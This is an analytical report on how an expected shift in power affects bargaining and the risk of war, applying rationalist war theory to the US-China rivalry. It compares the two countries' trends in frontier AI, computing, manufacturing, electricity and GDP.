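# Shifting-power bargaining when the United States gains in AI and China gains economically

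## How a coming shift in power affects bargaining

States that quarrel over territory, trade or technology usually settle by negotiation, and the terms depend on what each could get without an agreement. The standard result in political science is that when both sides expect the balance of power to shift, the state growing stronger has reason to postpone a settlement and the state growing weaker has reason to want one now. If the expected shift is large enough, the two may fight even though a deal would have left both better off.

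Theorists worked out the standard result for a simpler case, in which one state rises and the other declines. The rivalry between the United States and China doesn't fit that case neatly. The United States is gaining in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, while China is gaining in manufacturing, energy and perhaps overall economic weight.

### Why rivals usually have a deal to make

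The theory starts from the puzzle of why two sides fight rather than settle, which James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made central to the field. Fighting costs lives and money and destroys some of what they are fighting over, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would eventually produce.

In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less, and every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better than war for both. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two states c_A and c_B as fractions of the disputed good, both prefer any division that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B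 to war. This bargaining range is as wide as the sum of the two costs, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal.

Bargaining power here is the share of a disputed good that a state can expect, given what it would get without an agreement. Suppose two states dispute a good worth $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If one state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 per cent, war becomes worth $50 to that state and $10 to the other. The range of shares for the stronger state that both sides would prefer to war moves from $30–$70 to $50–$90, so the terms change without any fighting.

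For the bargaining range to exist, there must be some true probability of victory, leaders must not prefer a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value, and the good must be divisible. Divisibility seems the weakest of these assumptions, since two princes cannot share a throne, but Fearon thought that side-payments and links to other issues would usually solve this problem. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that two states could award even an indivisible prize by lottery, at the same odds a war would give them, and avoid the costs of fighting. If they do not, the reason is that the loser of the lottery might refuse to hand over the prize.

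That leaves two broad reasons for rational states to fight. The first is private information. If each player in the $100 game is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can give both that much. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. The second reason applies even when neither side has private information, and it is the one that matters when power is shifting.

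### Refusing today's price

The rising state is the one that both sides expect to gain bargaining power over a stated period, and the declining state is the one they expect to lose it. These labels describe only the direction of change, so a declining state may still be much stronger than the rising one.

Suppose two states are bargaining over a single good worth 1. Under today's balance of power they would split it evenly, but both know that by next year the rising state will be able to get 0.7. While the dispute stays unsettled, it disrupts trade, ties up forces and keeps both sides from using the good. Each side loses 0.05 from this delay.

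If they wait, the rising state ends up with 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 and the declining state with 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. A permanently binding deal signed today is better for the rising state if it gives that state more than 0.65. It is better for the declining state if it leaves that state more than 0.25, which means giving the rising state less than 0.75. Both states are therefore better off signing any such deal that gives the rising state between 0.65 and 0.75 than waiting. At 0.7, each is better off by the 0.05 it would have lost to delay.

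An offer of 0.5 falls well short of that range, so the rising state will reject it, but it has no such reason to reject 0.7. To outsiders, a government that rejects a settlement based on today's balance of power looks much like one that wants no settlement. Only an offer based on the future balance would distinguish the two. Similarly, a declining state that presses for an early deal at 0.5 may look more conciliatory than its rival when it is trying to secure terms that will soon be unavailable.

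How strongly the rising state holds out depends on how much it expects to gain by waiting compared with how much it loses from the delay. Here it gains 0.2 and loses 0.05. If it lost more than 0.2 from the delay, it would accept the even split immediately. If neither side lost anything from delay, the bargaining range would shrink to the single point 0.7, and neither would have a reason to settle quickly.

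Signing at 0.7 is politically difficult because the declining state's leaders must give up something their rival cannot yet take. Signing is still the better choice arithmetically, provided the deal is binding.

### When promises do not bind

No court or police force can make states keep their agreements, a condition political scientists call international anarchy. Branislav Slantchev explains in his lecture notes *Rationalist Theories of War* that a state can therefore rely on a promise only if the other side will still want to keep it when the time comes. A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

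A two-period example shows how this can lead to war. In each period, two states bargain over a good worth 1, such as a year's trade revenue. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the good in both periods. Fighting costs each side 0.1 in either period. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period, but only 0.3 if it waits until the second.

War today is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining state. To avoid war, the rising state can offer at most all of today's good, which is worth 1. In the second period the rising state sets the terms, and it only has to offer what its weakened rival could get by fighting then, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, less than the 1.5 it expects from war, so it attacks.

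Yet both states would prefer some divisions to this war. An 80–20 split in each period would give the declining state 1.6 and the rising state 0.4, compared with 1.5 and 0.3 from war. The rising state would sincerely agree to this today. In the second period, however, it could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, three times its promised share of 0.2. Both states can see from the start that it would then demand new terms and that the declining state would have to concede.

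A smaller shift leaves room for peace:

| | Chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3 | Chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Most the declining state can get in period one | 1 | 1 |
| What it can then expect in period two | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Peace at best | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Result | War | Peace |

With the fall from 0.6 to 0.4, the rising state can avoid war without giving up everything today. A first-period share of 0.8 gives the declining state a total of 1.1, the same as it could get by fighting, and any larger share makes peace strictly better for it. If the rising state offers just over 0.8, it ends up with about 0.9, compared with 0.7 from a war.

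MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, lecture slides from a 2023 course on international relations, derives a rule for this version of the game. If both periods count equally, war follows when the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles. That chance rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in one case, which meets the condition, and from 0.4 to 0.6 in the other, which does not. The rule does not depend on the cost of fighting because the declining state bears that cost either way, directly if it fights now and through worse terms if it waits.

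That result assumes that the rising state keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding a second-period war. Slantchev lets it give the whole saving to the declining state, which is the most it can credibly offer. The declining state could then expect 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 later, and peace would be worth 1.4. This is still less than the 1.5 it expects from war, so the large shift ends in war under either assumption, though slightly higher costs of war would make peace the better choice.

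On Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the worse settlement it would have to accept once its rival held the stronger position. It does not expect an attack, so assurances that the rival has no plans for war do not remove that fear.

Fearon's historical case is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking Germany or Austria-Hungary, and Austrian leaders thought that such pressure might endanger their empire from within. Russia had good reason to promise restraint, if only to prevent an attack while it was still relatively weak. But Fearon argues that the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. The case only partly supports the theory. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would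 accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and Fearon concludes that fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk a war but was not enough to cause one.

### How large the shift has to be

Powell showed that the same arithmetic explains conflicts that look quite different, including coups and long civil wars. The argument rests on four assumptions. Two parties divide a stream of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use some form of power to lock in a share. Doing so destroys part of the stream. The amount each can lock in changes over time.

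Write R(t) for what the rising state can secure by force at time t, D(t) for what the declining state can secure, B for the value of the whole stream, and δ for the weight the parties put on the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down when

δR(t+1) − R(t) > B − [R(t) + D(t)].

The two states go to war if the growth in what the rising state can take by force exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is the value they save between them by not fighting.

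The two-period example needs a small adjustment because its stream ends after the second period. When the declining state's chance falls from 0.8 to 0.3, war at the start is worth 1.5 to it and 0.3 to the rising state, out of a total of 2, so the surplus is 0.2. One period later the rising state can secure 0.6 by force. This gain of 0.3 is larger than the surplus, so the condition holds. When the chance falls only from 0.6 to 0.4, the condition fails. Only one period is left to fight over by then, so the amount the rising state can secure by force falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

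Powell's condition simplifies further when states are very patient and the periods never end. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps once, from p to p + Δ, and war destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the declining state fights when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a tenth of those benefits, the declining state fights when the jump exceeds about 11 percentage points. If war destroys half, no jump is large enough to make it fight, because the jump would have to exceed 100 percentage points.

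Open war between nuclear-armed rivals would be ruinous, so on this formula it is a poor answer to almost any shift in power. Less destructive kinds of conflict can still be worthwhile. Preventive action means using force, sabotage or economic restriction now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and some of it does very little damage compared with war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) applies the model to trade. A declining power will start a trade war that hurts both sides if the coming shift is substantial and the harm is small. The rising power may do better to leave an inefficient trade barrier in place, because the barrier reduces what its rival could win.

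The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because bargainers can adjust to a slow shift a little at a time. The limit on what the rising state can offer up front also matters. Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, describes this limit as a kind of liquidity constraint, because the rising state will have a lot of bargaining power later but can offer no more than today's good now. Credit or outside help would ease the constraint.

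In the same chapter, Powell acknowledges a weakness in the theory. It depends on a shift in power larger than the entire bargaining surplus, and Powell concedes that readers may find such a large shift implausible. States also choose how much to spend on arms, so a declining state can often offset part of a shift against it. The best statistical evidence Powell could cite came from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control of a legislature tend to entrench their policies. Votes and seats can shift power abruptly there because strong institutions define what a majority is worth, and international relations have no equivalent. Powell left open how much the mechanism matters in practice.

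In a laboratory experiment, declining players attacked more often when theory predicted they would, but the difference was smaller than predicted. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had students in Nanjing play a two-stage game in which the declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 0.8 in the first stage to 0.3 in the second. Unlike in the example above, a fight cost each player half of one stage's prize, and a fight in the second stage cancelled the first stage's division. Theory predicted that the declining player would always attack in the first stage, and the actual rate was 56.6 per cent. When the chance started at 0.7, theory predicted no attacks, and the rate was 41.0 per cent. When the rising player could make a binding offer for both stages, theory again predicted no attacks, and the rate was 44.3 per cent.

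A smaller shift and a binding promise each reduced fighting, but neither came close to ending it. This is partly because rising players who could make binding offers often offered too little. In 42.2 per cent of cases, their total offer was less than the declining player could expect from war. The players did understand the commitment problem. In the baseline game, which had no binding offers, rising players gave away an average of 8.3 tokens out of 10 in the first stage and 0.47 in the second, and their non-binding announcements about the second stage had no detectable effect on whether the declining player attacked.

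Economic prospects may matter separately from relative power. In Powell's later model, hard times make fighting more likely because the rising side has less to hand over today. In an experiment reported by Villeval, also involving a contest between rivals, conflict was highest when players faced declining economic prospects and lowest when prospects were improving.

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides know how large the shift will be, which also rules out hidden arms programmes. Slantchev points out that uncertainty can help keep the peace, because a declining state may choose not to fight if it thinks its losses might be mild. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar view in asking whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Such a promise would be hard, though perhaps not impossible,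 to make credible if adversaries were very confident that the advantage was coming and that Washington would want to use it. If they remained quite unsure, measures to show restraint could reassure them enough to keep them from starting a preventive conflict. The paper considers this second situation more realistic.

### One quantity moving one way

All of these models represent power as a single number. In Fearon's model, the rising state's chance of victory increases once and then stays constant, and Powell's simplest case adds a single increment, Δ, to a single probability, p. The two states' chances of winning must sum to one, so when one state's chance rises, the other's falls by the same amount. At any given time, one state is rising and the other is declining, and both know which is which.

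Discussions of the United States and China often follow this pattern but differ in how they measure power. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* raises the prospect of armed conflict involving China as its economy overtakes the American one in size, which makes China the rising state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a lead in AI, which could raise fears that the balance of power was shifting and, in the extreme case, tempt the side falling behind to strike. If the United States holds that lead, it is the rising state.

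Two rivals can each gain on a different source of power at the same time, a situation called "opposed trends" in this report. There is still an overall p on any given date, because a war or negotiation would still have odds. But p no longer has to move steadily in one direction, and two governments that weigh AI and industry differently can disagree from the same facts about which of them is rising.

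## What the United States and China are each gaining

The case for opposed trends rests on the claims that the United States is gaining in AI and that China is gaining economically, and both need qualifying. The United States leads in frontier AI, but its lead over China has fluctuated since early 2025 without a steady trend. China's lead in electricity and in the volume of goods it makes keeps growing, though its GDP at market exchange rates is a smaller fraction of American GDP than in 2021.

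Level means who is ahead at a given moment, and trend means whose relative position is improving. Suppose one country has 90 units of computing power and its rival has 10, and a few years later they have 160 and 40. The leader has added 70 units and its rival only 30, but the leader's share of the total has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent. Measured by share, the leader is declining.

### The gap between the best models

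Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many standard tests into one index of capability. It measures the gap on a given day by how long ago the best American model was at the level of the best Chinese model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four months to a peak of 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was roughly eight months.

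The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found about the same gap in April 2026. CAISI estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model from the pattern of right and wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The newest American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, which means it had roughly 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

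DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models only two months old. They differ from CAISI's because of the choice of tests. On one mathematics contest, V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is not a neutral party, but it committed to its list of tests before it had the results.

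The same pattern appears in comparisons of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is similar to the gap between Chinese and American ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds open models roughly 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can train their models towards public ones.

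In mid-2026 the US lead in AI narrowed on most measures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, performed on par with an American model from the previous December and, in cyber skills, with one from February. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), found that leading open models were 4–7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

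Then in July the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, the work of building what a website's users see. Broader tests still put K3 behind the US frontier, contrary to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which described an overnight reset of the race. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated that K3 was 4.4–5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. The lag was only 1.2–1.6 months on another popular index, from Artificial Analysis, but agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of that index.

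The gap was widest in offensive cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by British and American government institutes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 real software flaws, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

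The most recent assessment, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), reported in late November that the gap could widen again, to nine months. It cited American export controls, a Chinese chip industry that is still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

| Period | Comparison | Chinese lag |
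|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025, average | Epoch AI, general index | 7 months |
| End of 2025 | Same index | About 8 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Late 2026, possible | Ahmed | Up to 9 months |

Whether the gap has widened or narrowed since early 2025 depends on the month. According to *How far behind are open models?*, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. It grew during 2025, shrank in the first half of 2026 and may now be growing again.

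SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* offers an explanation for this zigzag. One leading laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap until the next advance. A single measurement can therefore mislead, because the lead looks largest just after an advance and smallest just before the next. SemiAnalysis also finds that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each generation. If that continues, the long-run trend in the lag favours China.

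Several widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May and 10–15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October. Stanford University's AI Index had already put it at 2.7 per cent in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). These percentages clearly don't all measure the same thing. The previous edition of the Stanford index gave 1.7 per cent for February 2025, so by that measure the American lead grew slightly over the year. Percentage gaps also shrink automatically on tests with a maximum score, because the leader runs out of room to improve.

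### What a lag in months leaves out

All the lags in the table are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A forward-looking gap measures how long China will need to match the models the United States has today. Anthropic released one such model, Mythos Preview, to a limited group of users in April 2026. scaling01 estimated that, on current trends, Chinese models would match it around March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a range of about 9–14 months. That gap is twice K3's backward-looking lag, but it is a forecast, and scaling01's trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index show China overtaking the United States in late 2027.

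The United States could gain in usable capability even if China's lag in months stayed the same, provided AI progress sped up. scaling01 estimates that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a country eight months behind has models that handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader's. If the doubling time were eight months, the same lag would mean tasks half as long.

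It is unclear how much of China's progress would continue without American help. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and use of American models. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too little computing power, and that they have stayed close through loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in that conclusion. If Anthropic is right, the past trend is a poor guide to the future, because the United States could close off some of the sources of Chinese progress.

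### Computing power, investment and revenue

The United States' lead over China is much larger in the inputs to AI than in the models themselves. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), surveyed about 500 large computing clusters and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China had 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the survey covered only a tenth to a fifth of world capacity.

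Spending by individual companies shows a similar imbalance. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more. The gap with Chinese giants such as Alibaba or ByteDance is probably smaller.

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the latest Stanford figures, reported by Caixin Global, more than double the $109 billion in the previous year's edition. In that earlier edition, private investment in China was about $9 billion. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's investment through government funds, so the true ratio that year was smaller than twelve to one.

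Revenue is harder to compare by country because the large technology firms don't report AI sales separately. The Chinese company Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. In the United States, OpenAI earned roughly $13 billion that year, more than a hundred times as much, and its revenue had more than tripled in a year.

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite this disadvantage, and copying may not be the only reason. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts think Chinese firms have chosen a leaner approach that may give up some performance for efficiency. CAISI's tests partly support this, since DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A chip shortage also limits how many copies of a good model a country can run at once, which benchmark scores don't measure.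 The claim that the United States is gaining in AI is therefore strongest for investment and computing power, and weakest for the quality of the best model.

### Factories and power stations

China has a large lead in manufacturing, but the trend in that lead depends on whether output is measured in money or in goods. The usual measure is value added, meaning what factories produce minus what they buy from other firms. According to World Bank data in current dollars, China's share of the world total fell from about 30 per cent in 2021 to about 28 per cent in 2024. The American share was roughly 16 per cent.

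The slip came from prices and exchange rates. Chinese factory-gate prices fell from late 2022 through 2025, and the yuan lost value against the dollar after 2021. Both changes lower the dollar value of each car or battery without reducing the number produced. By volume, China's industrial output grew by nearly 6 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, according to official figures. The Federal Reserve's index of American manufacturing output barely changed between 2021 and 2024.

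The UN Industrial Development Organization projected in 2024 that China would account for 45 per cent of world industrial production by 2030 and the United States for 11 per cent. China would have to gain share remarkably fast to reach 45 per cent, so the projection is more useful as a guide to the direction of change than as a precise forecast.

Electricity is the clearest case of a Chinese gain, because it is measured in kilowatt-hours, which exchange rates don't affect. The energy research group Ember reports that China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024 and the United States about 4,400. Chinese generation rose by more than 600 terawatt-hours that year and American generation by about 130. At that pace, China adds as much generation as the United States has in total about every seven years. This matters for AI as well as for industry because data centres need so much power.

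The difference in new capacity is even bigger. China installed about 277 gigawatts of solar and 80 gigawatts of wind power in 2024, while the United States added about 49 gigawatts of large power plants and batteries of all kinds. Unlike the generation figures, this comparison somewhat overstates China's lead, because a gigawatt of solar yields much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of gas or nuclear power.

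### Two measures of GDP

GDP at market exchange rates converts each country's output into dollars at the going rate. GDP at purchasing power parity adjusts for the lower prices of many things in China, so it comes closer to comparing what the two economies produce. Since 2021, China's GDP relative to that of the United States has moved in opposite directions on the two measures.

At market rates, China's GDP was about 76 per cent of American GDP in 2021 and about 64 per cent in 2024, according to World Bank and International Monetary Fund figures. The ratio stayed close to that level in 2025. At purchasing power parity, China's economy was about 20 per cent larger than America's in 2021 and about 30 per cent larger by 2024.

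Rounded official figures show where the fall at market rates came from. Between 2021 and 2024 China's real output grew by about 14 per cent and America's by about 8 per cent. American prices rose by about 14 per cent while Chinese prices hardly changed, and the yuan lost about a tenth of its value against the dollar. Multiplying these together gives

0.76 × (1.14 / 1.08) × (1.00 / 1.14) × 0.90 ≈ 0.63,

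which is close to the ratio in the published data. Growth alone would have raised the ratio to about 0.80. American inflation and the weaker yuan more than cancelled that gain.

The fall is still real, because China has to buy oil, foreign companies and imported chip-making machines, and lend to other governments, at market exchange rates. Its ability to do so fell relative to America's. Purchasing power is the better guide to what China can build at home with its own workers, including ships, missiles and power stations. China is rising in electricity, and in real output if the official growth figures are right, but its weight in world markets has fallen since 2021.

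More recent news suggests that China is still growing faster than the United States, though its growth has slowed. Its real GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.5 per cent higher than a year earlier, a faster rate than America's (Pringle, 2026, *Trump said China was headed for 'big trouble'*). The IMF also expects 4.5 per cent growth for the whole year, having cut its forecast in October partly because of higher energy prices (The New Indian Express, 2026, *IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%*).

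If China's economy grew at 4.5 per cent a year and the United States' at 2 per cent, with no further change in relative prices or the exchange rate, China's GDP would take almost eight years to return to its 2021 level relative to American GDP. A stronger yuan would shorten that considerably. Projections at market exchange rates therefore depend partly on currency movements, which economists forecast badly.

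### Is China near its peak?

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that China's long rise is ending. They say an ageing population, heavy debt, weakening productivity and growing foreign resistance will slow the country, and that leaders who think their country's best years are nearly over may take more risks.

The demographic evidence is solid. China's population has fallen every year since 2022, and in 2024 the UN projected that it would shrink by about 204 million people, a seventh of the total, by 2054. Most of the workers of the next two decades have already been born, so a higher birth rate now would barely change the size of the workforce before the late 2040s. The UN also projected that the American population would grow, mainly through immigration, although immigration fell sharply in 2025.

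How much population aging will weaken China is less certain. A shrinking workforce usually takes a fraction of a percentage point off annual growth, which a country can offset with later retirement and more machinery. China began raising its retirement ages in 2025, and in 2024 it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Caring for more elderly people will still take money that could have gone elsewhere.

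Debt may constrain China's economy sooner. According to the Bank for International Settlements, Chinese households, companies and governments together owe nearly three times the country's annual GDP, compared with about two and a half times in the United States. China's ratio has been rising, while the American ratio has fallen from its pandemic peak. The long property slump has also made Chinese consumers cautious, as The New Indian Express notes, so the economy depends more on exports and high-tech industry. The United States also has a debt problem, but it is concentrated in the federal government, which borrows in the world's main reserve currency.

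In *China Is Still Rising* (2024), Nicholas Lardy disputed the idea that China had peaked. He argued that China's dollar GDP had fallen relative to America's largely because of American inflation and high interest rates, and that the fall would probably reverse. The arithmetic above fits his explanation, but the ratio had shown no clear recovery by 2025.

Much of the disagreement over whether China has peaked comes from using "peak" to mean different things. China's economy is still growing, so its size hasn't peaked, but its growth rate peaked in 2007. Its position relative to the United States may have peaked in 2021 at market rates, but at purchasing power it will keep improving for as long as China grows faster. A slowdown from 8 per cent growth to 4.5 per cent by itself only slows China's rise relative to an economy growing at 2 per cent.

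The most serious doubt about that last point is whether China's official growth figures are accurate. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that China's economy grew by only 2.4–2.8 per cent in 2024, about half the official 5 per cent. If Rhodium was right, China had stopped gaining on the United States even in real terms, because the American economy grew by 2.8 per cent that year. China's electricity use rose by more than 6 per cent, which seems high for such slow growth, but heavy industry and electric vehicles can raise electricity use faster than GDP.

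### Who leads and who is gaining

The table lists the level and the trend separately for each measure. Where the most recent trend differs from the trend since 2021, it lists both.

| Measure | Who leads | Who is gaining | How sure the trend is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI model, lag in months | United States, by roughly 4–8 months | Neither steadily since early 2025 | Low: the gap reverses within months |
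| AI computing power | United States, by a wide margin | Probably the United States | Moderate: national data are patchy |
| Private AI investment | United States, by a wide margin | United States | High for private money; Chinese state funding is unclear |
| AI company revenue | United States | Probably the United States | Moderate: few companies publish comparable figures |
| Manufacturing, in current dollars | China, by nearly two to one | China slipped slightly from 2021 to 2024 | Moderate: prices and exchange rates drive it |
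| Manufacturing, by volume | China | China | Fairly high |
| Electricity generation | China, by more than two to one | China | High |
| GDP at market exchange rates | United States | United States from 2021 to 2024; little change in 2025 | Low for the future: it depends on the yuan |
| GDP at purchasing power | China, by about 30 per cent | China | Fairly high on official data; lower if Rhodium is right |
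| Population | China, by about four to one | United States | High |
| Total debt relative to GDP | United States has the lighter burden | United States | Moderate |

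## Which of the two is the rising state

Political scientists use different measures to decide whether the United States or China is the rising state. Some compare total output, while others compare armed forces or the wealth a country has left after meeting its own needs. Depending on the definition, China, the United States, both or neither would count as rising in recent years.

### Output and the approach to parity

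The best-known definition of the rising state comes from power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958 and later developed with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). In this theory, world politics is a hierarchy with one dominant state at the top, and the rising state is the challenger closing the gap with it. A challenger may catch up because countries grow at different rates. Tammen, Kugler and Lemke explain in *Power Transition Theory* that the potential for conflict is high when the two become roughly equal, especially if the challenger is dissatisfied with the existing order.

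Scholars in this tradition usually consider a challenger to be at parity when its power, often measured by GDP, is between 80 and 120 per cent of the dominant state's. At market exchange rates, China's GDP relative to that of the United States peaked in 2021 just short of that range, so the dangerous stage is still ahead, if it comes at all. At purchasing power parity, China had reached the top of the range by 2021 and has since moved past it, so the dangerous stage is already over.

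Estimates of when China overtakes the United States vary just as widely. *American Power* (Wu, 2026) dates the crossing to 2016, using GDP at purchasing power parity. On the Composite Index of National Capabilities, which researchers have long used to compare states, China overtook the United States in the 1990s, when its GDP at market rates was only about a tenth of America's. *Mid-Decade Great Power Geostrategic Dynamics* (Lynch, Mankoff and Saunders, 2025) reports that experts once expected China to pass the United States in GDP at market rates by the late 2020s. By the middle of the decade, the median forecast had moved to the late 2030s, and it assumed that several things would go well for China. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) uses a broader measure of capabilities. China overtakes the United States before 2060 in 26 of its scenarios,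 most often in the early 2040s.

The composite index gives a misleadingly early date because it rewards size, counting such things as population, steel and energy use. Chan (2014) points out in *So What About a Power Shift?* that this raises China's ranking and overlooks how productive its people are. Many poor farmers can produce a large total output but eat most of it, leaving little for a government to spend on anything else.

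AI fits into power transition theory only indirectly. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) proposes treating it as something that changes a country's demographic, economic and political capacity. On that view, an American lead in AI would add to national power only once it raised output or made the government more capable, which could take years. Wu, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, expects AI to drive the next round of American growth but thinks the returns have not yet matched the investment. In the meantime, the United States could be gaining in AI and still be classed as the declining state.

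Power transition theory also has a problem with timing. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), objects that a state has no reason to attack while it is still rising, since it could get what it wants more easily and with fewer losses by waiting. In bargaining theory, a rising state postpones a settlement for the same reason. So even if power transition theory correctly identifies the rising state, it may be wrong about which side will start a war.

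### Armed forces and the wealth behind them

John Mearsheimer separates military power from latent power, meaning the wealth and population from which a state can build armed forces. In *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he largely equates the balance of power with the balance of military power. By that measure, a country with a big economy and a weak army is not a great power, though its rivals have reason to worry that it could become one.

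Latent power depends on how much wealth a government can mobilise for defence and how advanced its industries are. Total output can be a misleading measure of both. Between 1815 and 1914, Russia's output was similar to Britain's, but much of it was food that peasants ate themselves, and Russian industry was far behind. Mearsheimer thought that total output exaggerated China's strength in the same way around 2000, when agriculture made up about 18 per cent of China's economy and 2 per cent of America's. Agriculture's share of China's economy has since fallen to about 7 per cent, so the objection is much weaker now.

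For the years from 1816 to 1960, Mearsheimer measured latent power with an index that gave equal weight to iron and steel production and to energy consumption. Today that index would put China far ahead, because China makes more than half the world's steel. For the years after 1960 he used total output, and the result on that measure again depends on how one converts yuan into dollars.

China's military gains are easier to establish. Lynch and colleagues, writing for the US National Defense University, describe noteworthy progress in its relative military strength across the Indo-Pacific, and Wu agrees that this progress has greatly undermined American pre-eminence in the Western Pacific. By Mearsheimer's definition, China is therefore the rising state, at least in its own region, although the United States still has the stronger armed forces worldwide.

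Copeland divides power into military, economic and potential power. Potential power covers resources that a country has not yet turned into output, such as population, raw materials, education and technology. Copeland argues that a state is most likely to start a major war when it has the strongest military but expects to decline, and that the danger grows when the decline looks deep and inevitable. A state whose economy and potential are also falling behind has the most to fear, because it cannot rebuild its military lead later. According to Wikisum's *Copeland*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, one of the theory's two main hypotheses is that a declining state will take more risks the more inferior it is in economic and potential power.

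The United States partly fits Copeland's description of the most dangerous kind of state. It has the strongest military, but its lead in the Western Pacific is shrinking, and China makes far more goods. Whether the rest of the description fits depends largely on AI, which counts as potential power until it raises output. If AI eventually enables the United States to build the ships and drones its factories now struggle to make, the decline is temporary. If it doesn't, the United States looks much like the state Copeland describes.

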